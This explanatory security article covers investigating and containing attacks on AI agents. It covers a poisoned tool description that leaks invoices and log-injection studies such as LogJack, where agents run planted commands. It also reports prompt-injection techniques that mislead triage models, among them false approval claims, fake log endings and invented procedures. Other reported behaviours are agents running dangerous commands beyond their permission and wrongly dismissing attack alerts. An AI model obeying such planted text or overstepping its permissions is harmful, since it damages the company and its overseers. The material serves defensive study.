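Stolen agent credentials are the quickest to check, because the harness's log, if it is complete, will have no matching tool call. A thief with Dana's password is harder to recognise, because they can sign in as Dana and ask the agent for the invoices. The harness would record an ordinary request from her, so the analyst has to check the sign-in log for an unfamiliar device or location.

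A request in Dana's name may also have come from a link. In CoSnitch, a link opened Copilot with the attacker's prompt already filled in, and a log of that conversation could show the prompt as the victim's. The analyst should check how the session started before accusing Dana.

In Copilot's audit log, `XPIADetected` points to an injection and `JailbreakDetected` to a malicious user, but the lack of a flag doesn't rule out either.

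An agent can overreach without an attacker. Dana might ask whether anything looks wrong with Alder Paper's account, and the agent might send every unpaid invoice for checking. If it still does this when its context contains the approved tool description and no other outside instructions, the company has no outsider to pursue and should narrow the agent's permissions or rewrite its instructions.

A session description from the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, compares an agent's unexpected behaviour to an insider threat. The comparison fits the logs, since both involve valid access. But a team that follows its usual insider procedure will start with the employee, and Dana did something wrong in only one of these four cases.

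### Other agents, containment and recovery

The invoice agent may not be the only one that read the altered description. The analyst can search for the description's hash, b81f, across all runs since the approved hash last appeared. Similarly, an analyst can search Microsoft's audit log for Copilot for a malicious document's ID to find everyone else whose session read it. The search should also cover agents that used the invoice agent's output, which may repeat the instruction in other words.

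Guidance from SANS and AWS in 2026 deals with containment. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS wrote it with three AWS specialists. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they want four layers of containment to take effect at once:

| Layer | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Revoke credentials and suspend sessions | Cancel the tokens of agent-invoice-03 |
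| Block outgoing connections | Block `enrich.example` |
| Disable tools and freeze the agent's state | Remove the enrichment tool and keep the memory as it is |
| Restrict data and log more | Close the invoice database to agents and record every query |

If one layer fails, another can still limit the damage. For example, a cancelled token may keep working until it expires if the target system doesn't check for cancellations, but the agent can't send the data out through a blocked connection.

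The guidance also calls for circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it exceeds a set threshold. To choose thresholds, a team should monitor its riskiest agents first and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning its rules. Help Net Security points out that those agents keep running while the team collects the data. An attack during that period could also become part of the SIEM's baseline for normal activity, and 30 days of data may leave out quarterly work. A company can cover the gap with the guidance's other main recommendation, a policy that refuses every tool call not explicitly allowed. This policy needs no past data, but it has to limit arguments as well as tools.

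For recovery, *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends rebuilding everything the agent can change, such as its memory and search index, from a protected, known-good copy. Restored agents must not synchronise with infected ones, or the planted instruction will come back. Ordinary agents should have no access to the backups. *SoK* adds that the team should turn the incident into a regression test. In this case, the test would give a test agent the same altered description after every update.

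The finance company also has to tell the suppliers whose invoices leaked, because the thief could use the invoices to send convincing payment requests. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another survey, lists cleaning poisoned memory, replacing credentials and notifying those affected downstream among its topics for future research, so a company shouldn't expect a finished method for cleaning up after an agent whose memory has spread to other systems.

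### Blocking, pausing or alerting

The invoice theft was over before any analyst could have contained it, so a company has to choose its response before the agent acts. It can block a suspicious call, pause it until someone approves it, or let it through and raise an alert.

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is injected, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *C* the cost of stopping a legitimate one. Stopping the action pays when:

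p·L > (1 − p)·C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an attack could cause a $40,000 payment that the company could never recover. If a pause costs $20 of someone's time, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 0.05 percent. If an automatic block costs $500 because a legitimate supplier gets its money late, blocking is worthwhile only when the chance is above 1.2 percent. A rule with a precision of 0.45 percent, which is realistic when attacks are rare, therefore justifies pausing the payment but not blocking it.

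| Response | Speed | Best for | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Immediate | Irreversible actions the agent should never take | Work fails until someone intervenes |
| Pause for approval | Minutes or hours | Irreversible actions the agent sometimes has to take | A delay and a reviewer's time |
| Alert afterwards | The action has already happened | Actions that someone can undo cheaply | An analyst's time, with no delay to the work |

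Changing a calendar entry belongs in the last row. If the loss is $10 and a pause costs $20, the pause is justified only if the chance of an attack exceeds 67 percent. Sending data outside the company is always hard to undo, even when the agent has permission to send it.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch the attacks. A person who gets hundreds of approval requests a day will start approving them without checking, so a company can usefully require approval for only a short list of actions. Under the SANS and AWS guidance, high-impact actions go to a person whatever the model's confidence, while low-impact ones can run unattended when confidence is high. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends containing some behaviour at once and leaving the rest to human judgement.

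In one simulation, automatic containment was about three times as fast as human review but stopped about half as many attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated an imaginary company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published systems, with conventional attacks in its logs. Containment based on a language model's verdicts stopped 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and left people 6 alerts a day to review. Of the 16 automatic actions a day, 2 hit harmless activity. When people reviewed all 76 alerts a day, they stopped 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes.

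### How well AI systems triage alerts

Triage is the first review of an alert, in which someone closes it or passes it on for investigation. Since most alerts are false alarms, a security operations center has good reason to give this job to a language model. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a prototype classified all six test alerts correctly, but six alerts are too few to show that triage is easy for a model.

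Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues ran a much larger test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of recorded company logs through a working SIEM and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. Each agent saw one alert and had to search the logs for evidence. The five common agent designs missed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts.

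The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that the activity was harmless. When their searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 percent of attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it in a separate context, and a third decides, with stronger evidence required to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and passed on 18.4 percent of all alerts. This is much better than the common designs did on the same data, but the data was unusually easy. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a script that passed on only the alerts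 from those two rules would have missed 2.2 percent of attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The test is therefore weak evidence that the new system would work elsewhere, though it is good evidence that the common designs are unreliable.

Canale found a similar problem. A language model removed about 90 percent of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed every alert for 31 to 44 percent of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. The results improved when a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when its confidence was high. In three simulated periods, earlier stages detected 127 attacks. The policy and other fixed rules sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's decision, and the model, Gemini 4, missed none of the remaining 25. In three new periods, it missed four attacks.

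*REFINE* (2026) describes another safeguard, which lets its agent close more alerts only if it still catches every high-risk alert in the set used to improve it. This is a sensible condition, but an agent that meets it may still miss new attacks.

AI systems also struggle with the later steps of an investigation. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models disk snapshots from ten compromised cloud machines and asked for a report and a repair plan. The models reliably found problems that an alert had exposed but had trouble finding silent intrusions. No model detected and repaired everything on even one machine.

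### Attackers write part of the log

Unlike a conventional rule, a triage model may follow instructions in the logs it reads. Web servers log the address a visitor requests and the name of the visitor's browser, and login systems log the user name someone tried. An outsider can put instructions in any of these fields without a valid account. The log is therefore untrusted content even though the company's own machine wrote it, and a harness that labels internal logs as trusted would mislabel it.

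*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security company LevelBlue's research team, SpiderLabs, describes three demonstrations of the problem. A consultant hid instructions in records from a web server, a remote-login service and failed Windows logons, then asked three different models for summaries. The first two summaries replaced the attacker's network address with a false one. The third also replaced the name of the machine, which made a payroll computer look like the source of the attack. An analyst could have spent hours investigating the wrong machine. LevelBlue doesn't name the models or give a success rate, so the demonstrations show only that the attack can work.

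Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often text planted in logs misleads one older model, GPT-4o-mini. They put four types of text in simulated logs and asked the model to classify events, summarise them or recommend a response. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. A false claim that an administrator had approved the event made the model call 68 percent of attacks harmless. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and text that imitated the end of the log before giving a verdict succeeded in 96 percent of cases.

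Marking each field as untrusted data, filtering suspicious phrases and restricting the model to fixed answers all helped on average. Across all attacks and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6 percent without defences to 11.8 percent with fixed answers. But the false claim of approval succeeded 15 percent of the time when Pandey and Bhujang only marked the fields, and 33 percent when they also restricted the model to fixed answers.

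A plausible false explanation can be more effective than an instruction at getting a model to close a case. In Canale's tests, an attacker revised a text after each verdict, for example by claiming that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 56 percent of the cases it had previously kept open. The stronger Gemini 4 closed 17 percent after one attempt and still 17 percent after four. Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't solve this, because a false explanation can still mislead it when read as data.

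### LogJack

The danger grows when the model can also run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tests debugging agents that read cloud logs to find and repair faults. A triage agent with permission to fix what it finds would face the same attack. The benchmark plants 42 texts, or payloads, in application logs, error reports, software build records and CloudTrail events. Of these, 32 are attacks, including 6 that try to run the attacker's own code, and 10 are harmless controls. Some payloads are obvious, some imitate a company's repair instructions, and others split a command into pieces.

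On 9 and 10 April 2026, Shah ran each payload five times on each of eight models, for 160 attack trials per model. The agents had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The harness intercepted the commands, so none took effect. In the main test, Shah used a prompt that allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. In a second version, Shah instructed the agent to report its findings without fixing anything.

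| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
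| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

In the main test, six of the eight models tried to run the attacker's own code at least once, while the two Claude models never did.

Models sometimes acted unsafely even after recognising an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 115 trials and never ran the planted command, but in 31 trials it ran a dangerous command of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then ran the rest, which would have changed a production setting. Disguise also mattered, as GPT-4o resisted one obvious payload in all five trials but followed one that cited a fictitious company procedure in all five.

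Agents can overreach and run dangerous commands without any injection. Llama did so in 44 percent of control trials with harmless logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18 percent. So an investigator who finds a planted instruction in a log can't assume it caused every harmful command in the run.

Shah also ran the logs through commercial injection filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one, but it flagged a harmless control too. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results, so it couldn't catch any. That is a gap in coverage, but it doesn't measure how well the filter recognises attacks.

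All the filters that missed the payloads in the logs detected them once Shah removed the surrounding log format. A SOC might therefore do better by scanning each attacker-controlled field separately, although Shah didn't measure how many false alarms that would cause.

The percentages come from one test setup at one point in time. Shah wrote the payloads, used simple text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, and gave the agents broader tools than many companies would. Newer models may do better. Still, the results varied enough between models that a company has good reason to test the exact model and permissions it plans to use.

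### Read-only access, fixed fields and human approval

The simplest safeguard is to give a triage agent no tools that change anything. The prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* could only read, and it logged every decision. Withholding those tools is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent to report problems without fixing them, an instruction Llama did not follow in nearly a third of LogJack's attack trials.

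A model with read-only access can still wrongly close an alert, which can do as much harm as a bad command. A fixed policy should determine which alerts the model may close, as in Canale's later tests. Alerts about payments or outgoing data should always reach a person. For the rest, the model can add evidence and reorder the queue. Analysts should review a random sample of the alerts it closes.

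The second safeguard is to give the model fields that the harness has computed in place of the raw text. For the invoice alert, these could be:

```json
{
  "tool_id": 17,
  "destination_type": "outside_supplier",
  "description_changed": true,
  "invoices_requested": 1,
  "invoices_sent": 30,
  "human_approval": false
}
```

The attacker can't put a sentence in any of these fields. Wrapping raw text in labels, as Pandey and Bhujang did, leaves the attacker's words in the prompt. Even a file name or an argument name can contain an instruction, so the harness should replace names with IDs. But these fields are simple enough that an ordinary rule could often make the decision, so the model adds little. A model is more useful for explaining what the planted text was meant to do, and a separate one can read the raw text for this purpose if it has no tools and no control over the alert.

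A person should approve any repair that changes a system. Shah suggests a policy that allows reads automatically, requires approval for changes, and blocks direct system commands and changes to access rights. The approval screen should take its details from the original log record instead of the model's summary. In SpiderLabs' third demonstration, an analyst who trusted the summary could have disconnected the payroll computer and left the attacker's machine online.
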